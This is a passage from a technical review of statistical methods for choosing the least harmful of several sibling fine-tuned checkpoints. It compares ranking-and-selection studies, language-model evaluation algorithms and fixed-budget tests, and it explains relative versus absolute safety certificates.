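Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that sharing random numbers can change the ranking of three or more models when a judge compares two responses side by side and picks the better one. This can happen even with unlimited data, because sharing random numbers changes how often the responses tie. A ranking by harm rate doesn't have this problem, because each harm rate is an average over one checkpoint's own responses.

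## Savings measured in simulations and on language-model benchmarks

Engineers who simulate factories, queues or bank branches have faced the developer's problem for decades. They want to find the best of several designs, each simulated run takes computing time, and all the designs can receive the same random inputs, such as the same sequence of customer arrivals. Their experiments provide the best available measurements of how much a selection procedure saves when its options are correlated. Researchers have also tested selection methods on recorded answers from language models, but those methods mostly save evaluations by means other than correlation.

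### Simulated systems with the same random inputs

*Using Common Random Numbers for Indifference-Zone Selection and Multiple Comparisons in Simulation* (Nelson and Matejcik, 1995) presents two procedures that use shared inputs to choose the best simulated system with fewer runs. One is valid for any dependence between the systems' results, but it is conservative. The other is exact only if the dependence has a particular form, and may otherwise err slightly more often than it should. Their guarantees apply when the best system leads by at least the indifference zone, which is the smallest gap the engineer considers worth detecting.

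Malone, Kim and colleagues (2005), in *Performance of Variance Updating Ranking and Selection Procedures*, tested two later procedures of this kind, KN and KN++. Much like Pairwise-BAI, both test in rounds and eliminate a system that trails another by more than a margin based on the variance of the difference between the two. KN estimates this variance from the first ten rounds only, while KN++ updates it every ten rounds.

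In the hardest reported case, the best system leads 24 others, all tied for second place, by exactly the indifference zone. The results are normally distributed, and the table gives the average total number of observations.

| Correlation | KN | KN++ | Measured saving for KN++ | Saving predicted by 1/(1 − ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,014 | 5,906 | | |
| 0.25 | 8,854 | 4,499 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
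| 0.5 | 6,635 | 3,035 | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 4,158 | 1,574 | 3.8 times | 4 times |

Correlation reduces the number of evaluations KN++ needs by almost exactly the factor the simple formula predicts, even though the formula assumes equal variances and these systems had unequal ones. The reduction for KN is smaller, a factor of 2.6 at a correlation of 0.75. When the systems are independent, updating the variance estimate by itself reduces the evaluations needed by nearly a factor of two.

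Correlation saves much less when the choice is easy. When the systems' averages were spread out and their variances were lower, KN++ used 437 observations at a correlation of 0 and 282 at 0.75. All 25 systems have to complete the first ten rounds, which takes 250 observations whatever the correlation.

Malone and colleagues also tested KN++ on yes/no data. In one test, the best of three systems succeeded 85% of the time and the other two 79%, equivalent to three checkpoints with harm rates of 15%, 21% and 21%. As the correlation rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the total number of observations fell from 475 to 245. But the share of runs in which KN++ chose the best system also fell, from 94.9% to 91.3%, against a target of 95%.

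Tests with two and four systems gave similar results. The best system again succeeded 85% of the time, and the others all trailed it by the same gap.

| Systems | Gap | Observations, correlation 0 | Observations, correlation 0.5 | Correct choice, correlation 0 | Correct choice, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 238 | 116 | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| 2 | 3 points | 893 | 430 | 95.1% | 93.7% |
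| 4 | 6 points | 767 | 373 | 95.3% | 90.7% |
| 4 | 3 points | 2,871 | 1,408 | 95.7% | 94.6% |

A correlation of 0.5 halves the number of observations in every row, as the formula predicts. The loss of accuracy is smaller when the gap is narrower, because the tests then run longer, which improves the variance estimates.

By the same calculation as before, Pairwise-BAI would need far more pulls, about 48,000, to choose among the three systems if they were independent. KN++ can use so many fewer because its guarantee is only approximate for tests of this length, and because the researchers set the indifference zone equal to the true gap, which a developer would not know.

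If a procedure doesn't measure the correlation between systems, that correlation can make it more accurate but doesn't reduce the number of observations it needs. Edward Paulson's older method for yes/no data assumes that the systems are independent. When Malone and colleagues raised the correlation between two systems from 0 to 0.25, Paulson's method went from choosing correctly in 96.3% of runs to 98.8%, but the number of observations also rose, from 248 to 261.

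### Why correlated failures can end a test too early

Malone and colleagues give two likely reasons why KN++ misses its target. Its guarantee holds only in the limit of long tests, and variance is harder to estimate well when yes/no results are strongly correlated.

The second problem arises because correlation makes discordant rounds rare. In the three-system test, the best system and either of the others would be discordant in about 30% of rounds if they were independent, but in only 15% at a correlation of 0.5. The chance of seeing no discordant round in the first ten therefore rises from 3% to 19%. When that happens, the estimated variance is zero, and the original procedure would stop at once with an arbitrary choice. Malone and colleagues therefore made KN++ continue in steps of ten rounds until every variance estimate is above zero.

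A single discordant round is enough to defeat this safeguard. If exactly one of the first 30 rounds is discordant, the estimated variance is 0.033, while the true value is 0.148. KN++'s published formula then gives a margin of 0.032. One failure in 30 rounds is a difference of 0.033, which exceeds the margin, so the procedure eliminates whichever system failed, even if it is the best one. For each inferior system, the probability of this mistake is about 1.2% at a correlation of 0.5 and about 0.01% if the systems are independent. Extending the first stage from ten rounds to 30 should not help much, since one discordant round could still cause an elimination. In the experiment, it raised correct selection only from 91.3% to 91.6%.

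The variance estimates are right on average, but their errors don't cancel out. An estimate that is too high only prolongs the test until later rounds correct it, while one that is too low can end the test before it can be corrected.

Pairwise-BAI avoids this mistake with its small-sample allowance, and the betting test avoids it by not estimating a variance. After one discordant prompt, the gambler who started with $1 has $1.50, but needs $40 to eliminate one of three checkpoints at δ = 5%.

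The problem is worse in safety tests because discordant prompts are rare. For the rare-harm pair with nested failures, there is a 90% chance that the first ten prompts contain no discordant one, and a 37% chance that the first hundred contain none. A developer who adapted KN++ to such data would need a first stage of several hundred prompts.

### Stronger correlations and more options

Saad and colleagues tested Pairwise-BAI on simulated arms with normally distributed rewards. Their first experiment used ten arms with average rewards from 0.1 to 1.0. Every pair of arms had the same correlation, which they varied from 0 to 0.9. They compared the algorithm with three that ignore correlation, two of which knew the arms' true variances in advance. Their graphs show Pairwise-BAI gaining more as the correlation rises.

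The second experiment divided 16 arms into clusters. Arms in the same cluster had a correlation of 0.99, and arms in different clusters were independent. Pairwise-BAI needed fewer pulls as the clusters became fewer and larger. This supports the theory that correlated arms can eliminate each other even when the best arm is independent of most of them.

Checkpoints with yes/no outcomes could not reproduce these conditions. Neighbouring arms in the simulation differ by 0.1, but two checkpoints with harm rates that far apart, at 45% and 55%, can have a correlation of at most 0.82. A correlation of 0.99 at rates near 50% would require the two rates to be within about half a percentage point of each other.

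Görder and Kolonko (2018), in *Ranking and Selection*, isolate the value of the covariance more directly. Their Bayesian procedure, BayesRS, starts with no particular assumptions about the averages or correlations and updates its estimates as results arrive. It gives more simulations to the pairs whose order is least certain, and stops when the estimated probability of a correct selection reaches 95%. It runs every alternative on the same inputs in the same order, so alternatives with different numbers of results still share as many inputs as possible.

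One version of BayesRS used the full covariance of the 20 alternatives, and another treated them as independent. The version with the covariance needed fewer simulations, especially when the alternatives were positively correlated. Everything else was the same, so the difference must come from using the covariance.

BayesRS also needed fewer simulations than KN++, even when KN++ had an indifference zone ten times as wide. Part of this advantage arises because KN++ needs more simulations as the stated zone narrows, even if the actual gaps are much wider. BayesRS assumes normally distributed results, so a developer could not apply it directly to rare yes/no failures.

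### Predicting answers instead of collecting them

Most selection methods for language models use the similarity between models to predict answers not yet collected, rather than estimating the variance of a difference.

*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, 2024) starts from UCB-E, a standard fixed-budget algorithm. UCB-E adds a bonus to each model's average score and next tests the model with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as a model answers more questions. The algorithm soon favors the strong models and uses most of the budget on them.

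The second algorithm, UCB-E-LRF, also predicts missing scores using low-rank factorization. The scores form a table with one row per model and one column per question. In a simple case, each score is roughly the product of one number for the model and one for the question, so the algorithm can estimate these numbers from a few scores and fill in the rest. It then tests the chosen model on the questions whose predicted scores are least certain.

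The two algorithms found the best option with 5% to 15% of the evaluations in the full table. Most of this saving comes from not testing more than a hundred options equally, so it is little evidence of the value of correlation. The difference between the two algorithms is a better measure of that value. Plain UCB-E was better by 2 to 3% of the full table on easy problems, but predictions saved about 10% on the hardest ones.

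Those hardest problems also most resemble a choice between siblings. In one, the options were 205 prompts for the same model, Mistral-7B, on school mathematics questions. The researchers measure difficulty by adding up 1/gap² over all the inferior options, where the gap is how far an option falls behind the best. For the 205 prompts, the total is the same as if every other prompt were 4.4 percentage points behind the best. For a mix of different models and settings on the same kind of question, the equivalent gap is 7.7 points.

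Predictions can be wrong, however, and a model whose missing answers look better than they are may win unfairly. PULSE, the algorithm that Tolochinsky and colleagues published in May 2026, corrects for this. It works in four steps:

1. Learn a short list of numbers describing each question from the complete results of older models, and keep these fixed.
2. Estimate a matching list for each new model from the answers it has given so far, and use both lists to predict its remaining scores.
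3. Test the model on randomly chosen questions and use the prediction errors there to correct its estimated average.
4. Apply the UCB-E rule to the corrected averages to choose which model to test next.

If a model's predicted average is 80% but its real average is 70%, the actual score minus the predicted score on a randomly chosen question will average −10 points. Adding this difference to the predicted average gives an estimate that is right on average, however poor the predictions are. Poor predictions can still make the estimate noisier, so PULSE gives them less weight when past errors suggest they don't help.

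Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on recorded scores from about 4,400 public models, using the older half to learn about the questions. PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E to identify the best model 95% of the time. This saving comes from the predictions, because UCB-E already concentrates on the strongest models. A version without the correction, which treated predictions as real answers, did worse than UCB-E in every test.

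The guarantee is a lower limit on the probability of identifying the best model within the budget. It depends on the unknown gaps between models, so a developer can't use it to calculate how confident to be in the result. Many of the thousands of public models must share a base model, but the study doesn't report separate results for those that do.

Randomness in the responses limits how much prediction can save. PULSE reduces the variance of a model's estimated average by a fraction of up to ρ², where ρ is now the correlation between predicted and actual scores. If responses are random, the best possible prediction is the model's true probability of failing on each prompt, and ρ² then equals the prompt share. With a share of 0.46, the best possible predictions would save 46% of the evaluations, almost the same as the 45% saved by giving siblings the same prompts.

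The developer can't multiply these two savings, because both come from removing the differences between prompts. Once the predictions account for those differences, only the random part of each response is left, and sharing prompts doesn't reduce it.

For the rare-harm pair, with harm rates of 1% and 2%, the developer would still need most of the evaluations even with perfect predictions. If the risk is concentrated on 4% of prompts, as in the earlier example, perfect predictions would reduce the number of prompts per checkpoint from 880 to about 525. If the risk is spread over 40% of prompts, the number would fall only to about 860.

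### Saving human grading

Human graders are often the most expensive part of an evaluation. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to divide a limited number of human scores when evaluating machine translation systems. It replays 37 past evaluation campaigns, which had 15 systems and 570 texts on average.

One of the simplest methods was also one of the best. It tests each system with a probability inversely proportional to its current rank, so the leader is twice as likely to be tested as the runner-up. Each method was scored on how well its ranking matched the ranking from all the data, with mistakes near the top counted more heavily. The score, which is 1 for a perfect match, averaged 0.951 for rank-based testing and 0.924 for testing every system equally. An idealised method that had all the test results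 in advance, and chose each test greedily, also reached 0.951.

Zouhar and colleagues describe translation systems as correlated arms, but correlation contributes little to this improvement. The formulas that decide which system to test next treat the systems' averages as independent. The researchers also tried predicting missing scores by adding a system's quality to a text's difficulty. With texts in random order, this barely changed the result for rank-based testing, which was 0.950. It raised the score from 0.949 to 0.962 when graders started with texts that were difficult relative to their cost, because the predictions corrected for the unequal difficulty of the texts each system had received.

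Correlation affects which texts the systems receive. Zouhar and colleagues prove that, under their model of scores, the difference between two systems is least noisy when both are scored on as many of the same texts as possible. All systems therefore work through one list in the same order. Testing the leaders more often gives up some of this benefit. If the leader has 400 scores and another system has 100, 300 of the leader's scores have no counterpart.

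They also warn that graders may change their standards as weak systems are eliminated and average quality rises. Safety graders could do the same as the more harmful checkpoints drop out. If graders score all the remaining checkpoints' responses to a prompt together, any change in standards should affect those checkpoints about equally.

Zouhar and colleagues list checkpoint selection among the uses of their method, which the 2026 edition of the translation competition has adopted. Testing ends when the budget runs out, so the method has no rule for stopping at a stated confidence.

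Graders can also save time by skipping prompts that won't help distinguish the candidates. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) introduces Select-LLM, a method for cases where every model has already responded to every prompt and only the grading is expensive. Select-LLM estimates the probability that each model is the best and updates it as grades come in. At each step, it sends graders the prompt on which the leading models' responses differ most.

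Select-LLM was compared with five other ways of choosing prompts, using recorded answers from 156 models and 23 datasets. To name the best model in every trial, it needed between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest alternative for each dataset. With fewer labels than that, however, it could make larger mistakes than random selection. On one set of school mathematics problems, with enough labels for Select-LLM to name the best model 70% of the time, its choice scored at least 14.4% below the best model in the worst 5% of trials. For randomly chosen prompts, the figure with the same number of labels was 2.4%.

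Select-LLM has no proven guarantee yet, and Durmazkeser and colleagues leave stopping rules to future work. Favoring prompts where the models' responses disagree could also mislead a safety test, because one checkpoint may be worse than another on the prompts where their wording differs most and still be safer over the whole test set. Differences in wording are also a poor guide to differences in harm, since two refusals can be worded very differently.

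A developer could get much of the benefit more safely by choosing prompts at random and having an automated judge screen the responses. In the earlier calculation, the betting test needed about 700 prompts for the rare-harm pair with nested failures, which gives 1,400 responses, about 21 of them harmful. If the judge flagged all of those and ten harmless responses for each, experts would grade only about 230. The comparison would remain valid as long as the judge missed no harmful responses, or at least did not miss more from one checkpoint than from the other. The developer would still pay for all 1,400 responses, so screening would save little for agents whose rollouts cost more than the grading.

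### Applying these results to sibling checkpoints

The savings in these studies are hard to compare because the baselines differ. The table also shows how each study uses the similarity between options and whether its method offers the fixed-confidence guarantee that a developer would want.

| Study | Compared with | Use of similarity | Fixed confidence | Options tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malone and colleagues | KN and Paulson's method | Covariance | Approximate | Simulated data |
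| Saad and colleagues | Algorithms that ignore correlation | Covariance | Yes | Simulated data |
| Görder and Kolonko | KN++ and a version without covariance | Covariance | Approximate | Simulated data |
| Zhou and colleagues | Non-adaptive testing | Prediction | No | Different models, or one model with many prompts |
| Tolochinsky and colleagues | UCB-E | Prediction | No | Public models |
| Zouhar and colleagues | Equal testing of all systems | Shared texts, some prediction | No | Translation systems |
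| Durmazkeser and colleagues | Other ways to choose prompts | Disagreement between responses | No | Public models |

The result most likely to apply to checkpoint selection comes from the simulations with yes/no data, where a correlation of 0.5 halved the number of observations. Sibling checkpoints with the same safety data have a pull-level correlation of about 0.45, which is close to the simulated value. However, the simulated failure rates were 15% or more, and a developer who wants the promised error rate would have to replace KN++ with something like the betting test.

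Dropping weak candidates early will probably save less when the candidates are sibling checkpoints. The language-model studies started with from a dozen systems to more than a thousand models, many of them far behind the leader. A developer choosing among five siblings may have no weak candidates to drop. If one has a harm rate of 1% and the other four have rates of 1.5%, the developer has to test all five until nearly the end.

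Prediction could be more useful, because a developer often has complete results from earlier checkpoints on the same prompts, the kind of record PULSE needs. But the predictions may fail where the new checkpoints have changed. For example, after Chang and colleagues replaced the safety data, siblings' failures on the WildJailbreak prompts overlapped much less, so the old checkpoints' results on those prompts would not predict the new ones' results well. PULSE should then give the predictions little weight and work much like UCB-E.

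Researchers could measure how many evaluations Pairwise-BAI, the betting test and PULSE each save on siblings, at least for small models that fail often, without running any new models. Chang and colleagues have already collected responses to the same prompts from 75 pairs of siblings. Researchers could replay each method on those responses, as three of the language-model studies did with recorded scores or answers.

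## Small differences between siblings and a budget that runs out

The main objection to expecting a saving from shared ancestry is that siblings may differ too little in safety for a developer to tell them apart cheaply. It has three premises:

1. Shared ancestry makes checkpoints fail on the same prompts, which lowers the variance of the difference.
2. Shared ancestry also brings their harm rates closer together.
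3. The number of evaluations needed is proportional to the variance of the difference divided by the squared gap.

Sibling checkpoints may therefore take more evaluations to tell apart than unrelated ones, even though comparing siblings on the same prompts still takes fewer evaluations than comparing them on separate prompts.

With a prompt share of 0.46, siblings tested on shared prompts need about 15% fewer evaluations than unrelated models with the same gap. That advantage disappears if the siblings' gap is just 8% narrower.

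### What happens as siblings become more alike

A simple model shows how the cost grows. Suppose checkpoint B's probability of responding harmfully to each prompt is checkpoint A's probability plus s × d. The value of d differs between prompts but stays fixed, while s is a single number that sets how far apart the checkpoints are. The gap is s times the average of d. The variance of the difference is s² times the variance of d, plus the response variances of both checkpoints, which add up to R. Dividing by the squared gap gives

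(variance of d) / (average of d)² + R / (s² × (average of d)²)

The first term comes from differences between prompts and doesn't contain s, so it stays the same however similar the checkpoints become. The second comes from randomness in the responses, which doesn't shrink as the checkpoints become more similar, so halving s roughly quadruples this term.

For example, suppose A fails half the time on 40% of prompts and never on the rest. B behaves like A, except that its failure probability is higher by s on half of those risky prompts. At s = 0.5, A's harm rate is 20% and B's is 30%, as in the common-harm pair. The table shows what happens as s falls, with δ = 5%.

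| Gap | Prompt term | Response term | Prompts needed, shared | Prompts needed, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4 | 15 | about 57 | about 110 |
| 5 points | 4 | 75 | about 240 | about 420 |
| 2.5 points | 4 | 315 | about 960 | about 1,600 |
| 1 point | 4 | 1,995 | about 6,000 | about 9,800 |

Using shared prompts reduces the number of evaluations needed by between 39% and 49% at every gap. But distinguishing the checkpoints one point apart with shared prompts still takes more than 50 times as many prompts as distinguishing the common-harm pair with separate ones.

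Sharing random numbers between the checkpoints would slow this growth. In the best case, B would fail whenever A does, and the number of prompts needed would rise from about 27 at a gap of 10 points to about 300 at a gap of one point. The technique is therefore most useful for the closest siblings, if it works on long responses.

In some other problems, the noise does shrink with the gap. In *Ultra Fast Medoid Identification via Correlated Sequential Halving*, Baharav and Tse (2019) look for the medoid of a dataset, the point with the smallest average distance to all the others. They estimate each candidate's average from its distances to a random sample of reference points, using the same sample for every candidate. In their datasets, the candidates closest to the best one also had the least noisy differences, so correlation helped most where the choice was hardest. However, measuring the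 distance between two points always gives the same result, so there is no equivalent of response noise. Checkpoints would behave like this only if their responses were nearly deterministic.

### Accepting a checkpoint that is close enough

The objection compares siblings with unrelated checkpoints, but a developer who already has five siblings can only choose how to test them. Testing them on shared prompts takes fewer evaluations than testing them on separate prompts, whatever the size of the gap between siblings.

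A very small gap also matters less. If two siblings have harm rates of 20% and 20.2%, choosing the less safe one adds two harmful responses per thousand prompts of the kind in the test. But a model that receives a million such prompts a day would produce 2,000 extra harmful responses daily. The developer can set a margin for how much extra harm is acceptable and look for a checkpoint whose harm rate is within that margin of the safest one's.

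The objection mostly doesn't apply to this goal, because the margin doesn't shrink as siblings become more alike. Suppose two checkpoints both have a harm rate of 20%, and the developer wants to confirm one is less than two percentage points worse than the other. With the margin in place of the gap, the usual formula at δ = 5% gives about 2,400 prompts if each checkpoint has its own set. If they share prompts, it gives about 1,540 for unrelated models and about 1,310 for siblings.

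The betting test can also check a margin, such as the claim that A is at least two points more harmful than B. The gambler then wins a small amount whenever the checkpoints agree, too, because agreement is evidence that they are close. If two siblings never disagreed, about 150 prompts would be enough to reject the claim.

### How far apart siblings are

Chang and colleagues' results support the second premise for siblings that differ only in the order of their fine-tuning examples. The fine-tuning seed accounts for only 19% of the variance in overall failure rates, so the typical gap between such siblings is √0.19, or about 44%, of the gap between models that share neither a base model nor a data recipe. After allowing for the siblings' higher correlation, telling them apart takes about 4.5 times as many prompts as telling apart the unrelated models. With the study's second judge, the seed's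 share is 28% and the factor is about three. Both factors are rough, but overall, shared ancestry increases the number of prompts needed to choose between such siblings.

Sometimes the seed matters more. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two harmless instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination and saving a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They scored the checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another. If those rates were exact, about 70 shared prompts would be enough to tell the checkpoints apart.

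That nine-point range makes the problem look easier than it is, for two reasons. The researchers sampled responses at a temperature of 0.7, so the range includes response noise as well as seed effects. At a prompt share of 0.46, noise alone would spread five equally harmful checkpoints over about 3.4 points on average. The range also runs from the safest checkpoint to the most harmful, while a developer has to distinguish the safest from the second safest. If harm rates follow a normal distribution, the two lowest of five are on average 29% of the full range apart, which is 2.6 points here. Detecting that gap would take about 930 shared prompts.

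Checkpoints from different stages of one run can differ much more. *Emergent misalignment* is harmful behaviour that spreads to unrelated topics after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the task, and stopping early prevented it. An earlier checkpoint from such a run could be far safer than a later one, and the developer would need few prompts to detect the difference.

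Training for longer doesn't always make a model more harmful. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four chat models on five harmless datasets. Harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes through the data and fell later. Some of the largest swings came from models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions, and these swings were at least partly due to judge error. The models had begun to answer safety questions with a single letter or word, and the judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. Judge error can therefore create a wide gap between siblings, and testing on more prompts wouldn't correct it.

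The most direct evidence on choosing between siblings concerns accuracy, not safety. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) saved 10 to 31 checkpoints from each of 75 fine-tuning runs. The best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy, which seems to leave plenty of room to gain accuracy by choosing well.

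Selecting checkpoints by validation accuracy hardly helped. For 60 of the runs, which trained models on mathematics, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on about 310 validation questions and tested it on new questions. On average it scored 0.01 points higher than the last checkpoint of the run, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. It did better in 9 of the 19 training configurations and worse in 10.

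Much of the measured difference between checkpoints was due to chance. When Chang, Zhang and Wu chose the most accurate checkpoint on half of the test questions, it beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half but by only 0.05 points on the other half. We would expect this from so few questions. If two checkpoints are right about 70% of the time and overlap as much as typical pairs of models do, the difference measured on 310 questions has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Harm rates may vary more over a training run than accuracy does, but a developer with a few hundred prompts faces the same problem.

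### What to report when several checkpoints remain

A developer with a fixed budget will often run out of pulls before eliminating all but one sibling. The developer can then reasonably report three things.

The developer can report the surviving set. If the elimination rule limits the chance of wrongly eliminating the safest checkpoint to 5%, the developer can be 95% confident that the safest one is among the survivors. Picking the survivor with the lowest observed harm rate is sensible, but the 95% confidence doesn't apply to that pick. The developer could also choose the most useful or cheapest survivor.

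The developer can instead report that a particular checkpoint is within a stated margin of the safest. This is often more informative, since a surviving set of four could contain four nearly identical checkpoints or one that is much worse than the rest.

If the smallest margin the data support is still too large to accept, the developer should report no decision, then run more evaluations or keep the current model. It's best to choose the acceptable margin before testing, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever margin the results support.

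### Methods designed for a fixed budget

Sequential halving is a standard method for fixed budgets. It divides the budget equally between stages, tests the remaining options equally in each stage, and then drops the worse half. *Halve-Then-Greedy* (2026) notes that the remaining options always have the same number of results, so ranking them by their averages is fair.

Baharav and Tse adapted this method to correlated options by giving every remaining candidate the same reference points, just as a developer would give every remaining checkpoint the same prompts. They proved an upper limit on the probability of a wrong choice. The limit depends on the noise in the differences between candidates, and the proof should carry over to yes/no outcomes. On a genetic dataset of 20,000 cells, their method made no mistakes in 1,000 trials, with an average of 2.4 distance calculations per cell. An earlier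 method that used separate reference points needed 121 per cell and was wrong 2.1% of the time. The two methods also divide the budget differently, so correlation may not explain the whole improvement.

Most theory for fixed budgets doesn't cover correlated options. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed budget needs no more pulls than fixed confidence for the same error probability, apart from logarithmic factors. The argument starts with the simple case where a developer knows how many pulls a fixed-confidence algorithm needs for each error probability δ. The developer can pick the δ that matches the budget, run the algorithm, and choose at random if it hasn't stopped in time. The algorithm stops with the wrong answer with probability at most δ and fails to stop in time with probability at most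 δ, so the total chance of error is at most 2δ.

The developer doesn't know how many pulls the algorithm needs. The researchers' method, FC2FB, therefore divides the budget among several runs, starting with a very small δ and increasing it each time. It accepts the answer from the first run that stops.

Balagopalan and colleagues assume that each pull shows the result of one arm, and none of their applications involves correlated arms. But their proof uses only the fixed-confidence algorithm's guarantee, so it should also hold for Pairwise-BAI. This wouldn't help a developer with 2,000 pulls and five siblings. With the recommended settings, FC2FB would divide the budget into eight runs of 250 pulls, or 50 rounds each. Pairwise-BAI couldn't stop that early even if one sibling never failed and the others always did, so FC2FB would return an arbitrary checkpoint. The researchers say their method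 is less practical for small problems because its runs don't share data.

Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, shows that no fixed-budget method is best for every problem. The paper compares each method with an ideal tester who knows all the arms' averages in advance and uses them to divide the budget among the arms. With three or more arms, every method has at least one problem on which its error probability falls more slowly than the ideal tester's as the budget grows. With five arms, the rate on some problem is at most 71% of the ideal tester's, so the method eventually needs at least 42% more pulls on that problem to reach the same small error. This is compatible with the result of Balagopalan and colleagues, which allows for logarithmic factors. Goldberger's proof assumes independent arms, so the exact figures may not apply to siblings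 tested on shared prompts.

Simulation theory has a similar gap. *Sample-Efficient "Clustering and Conquer" Procedures for Parallel Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (2024) notes that most selection procedures assume the alternatives are independent, although shared random inputs or shared test data can make them correlated.

Theory for margins is more developed, at least for independent arms. *Box Thirding* (2026) reports that recent work bounds the probability that a fixed-budget method picks an arm more than a set margin worse than the best. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether their conversion can give such a bound.

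### 2,000 pulls for five siblings

Suppose a developer has five siblings to choose from and a budget of 2,000 pulls, which would cost $3,680 at $1.84 each. The simplest plan is to give all five the same 400 prompts and test once at the end. A single test doesn't need the stricter thresholds required when testing after every round.

Any of four comparisons could wrongly eliminate the safest sibling, so each gets a quarter of the 5% error probability. Under the normal approximation, the developer eliminates a sibling if its observed harm rate exceeds another's by more than 2.24 standard errors of the difference. To find the margin for the sibling with the lowest observed rate, the developer subtracts each other sibling's rate from that rate, adds 2.24 standard errors of the difference, and takes the largest result. If the margin is zero or less, that sibling is the safest of the five with 95%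 confidence.

The table applies this plan to three groups of siblings:

- **Wide gaps:** one sibling has a harm rate of 20% and the other four have 30%.
- **Small gaps:** the rates are 20%, 22%, 24%, 26% and 28%.
- **Rare harm:** one sibling has a rate of 1% and the other four have 2%.

The calculations for shared prompts assume a pull-level correlation of 0.45 for the first two groups and 0.34 for rare harm, as in the earlier example where a few prompts account for most of the risk. The margins assume that observed rates equal the true rates.

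| | Siblings left on average, separate prompts | Siblings left on average, shared prompts | Margin, separate prompts | Margin, shared prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Small gaps | 3.7 | 3.0 | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Rare harm | 4.4 | 4.2 | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |

Shared prompts usually let the developer identify the safest sibling outright when the gaps between siblings are wide. When the gaps are small, shared prompts let the developer eliminate less than one extra sibling on average, but they reduce the margin by more than a third.

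The developer could also run betting tests after every round and stop as soon as one sibling remains. With wide gaps and shared prompts, this would take about 1,300 pulls on average and save a third of the budget. When the gaps are small, the budget would typically run out with four siblings left instead of three, because a test that allows stopping at any time requires stronger evidence to eliminate a sibling.

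Sequential halving would spend the same budget in three stages. All five siblings answer 133 prompts, the best three answer another 222, and the best two answer another 333. The finalists then have 688 results each instead of 400. When the gaps are small and the siblings at 20% and 22% reach the final, the method picks the wrong one about 11% of the time, compared with 17% after 400 prompts each. It also has about a 3% chance of dropping the safest sibling in the first stage.

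Sequential halving is a good way to choose a checkpoint, but it does little to justify the choice. With small gaps and 2,000 pulls, Baharav and Tse's lower bound on the probability of a correct choice is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. The method also works badly when harmful responses are rare. The safest sibling would produce only one or two in the first stage, and if the siblings' failures were nearly independent, the method would drop that sibling then about 14% of the time.

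When harm is rare, even the simple plan with shared prompts leaves most of the siblings as candidates. If the safest sibling has a harm rate of 1%, a margin of 0.6 percentage points means the chosen one could be 60% more harmful. To have an 80% chance of eliminating each of the more harmful siblings, the developer would need about 1,900 shared prompts, or 9,500 pulls across the five siblings. This would cost about $17,500, compared with about $25,800 for separate prompts.

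## What certifying the winner requires beyond picking it

A developer who picks the safest of several siblings can still end up with an unsafe model. In the earlier example with wide gaps, one sibling had a harm rate of 20% and the other four had 30%. With 2,000 pulls on shared prompts, the developer can usually conclude with 95% confidence that the first sibling is the safest, even though it responds harmfully to one test prompt in five.

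That conclusion is a relative certificate, which is a claim, at a stated confidence level, that one checkpoint is the safest of the group or within a chosen margin of the safest. An absolute certificate is a claim, also at a stated confidence level, that a checkpoint's harm rate is below a fixed threshold. If the developer's threshold is 1%, all five siblings are too harmful to deploy, even if the first is clearly safer than the rest.

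### How many harmless responses it takes

The simplest absolute test gives one checkpoint n random prompts and passes it only if every response is harmless. A checkpoint with harm rate p passes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the harm rate is below p, this probability must be at most 5%, which gives

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

A bound below 1% therefore needs 299 prompts, and a bound below 0.1% needs 2,995. For a small bound p, the number of prompts is close to 3/p. At $1.84 per prompt, these tests cost about $550 and $5,500. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

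Good checkpoints can fail this test too. A checkpoint with a harm rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% threshold, has about a one in four chance of producing at least one harmful response in 299 prompts. The developer can allow a few harmful responses if they fix the number in advance and use more prompts.

| Harmful responses allowed | Prompts for a bound below 1% | Prompts for a bound below 0.1% | Chance that a checkpoint at a tenth of the threshold passes |
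|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 | 97% |
| 3 | 773 | about 7,750 | 99% |

These numbers don't depend on how the other siblings behave. Comparisons need fewer evaluations when the prompts are shared, because some of the noise cancels in the difference, but an absolute test compares one checkpoint with a fixed number, so no noise cancels. If five siblings answer the same 299 prompts without a harmful response, the bound for each is still 1%. The developer could get a tighter bound by pooling the results of siblings known to have nearly equal harm rates, but correlation would make the pooled results less informative, since each sibling's results would partly repeat the others'.

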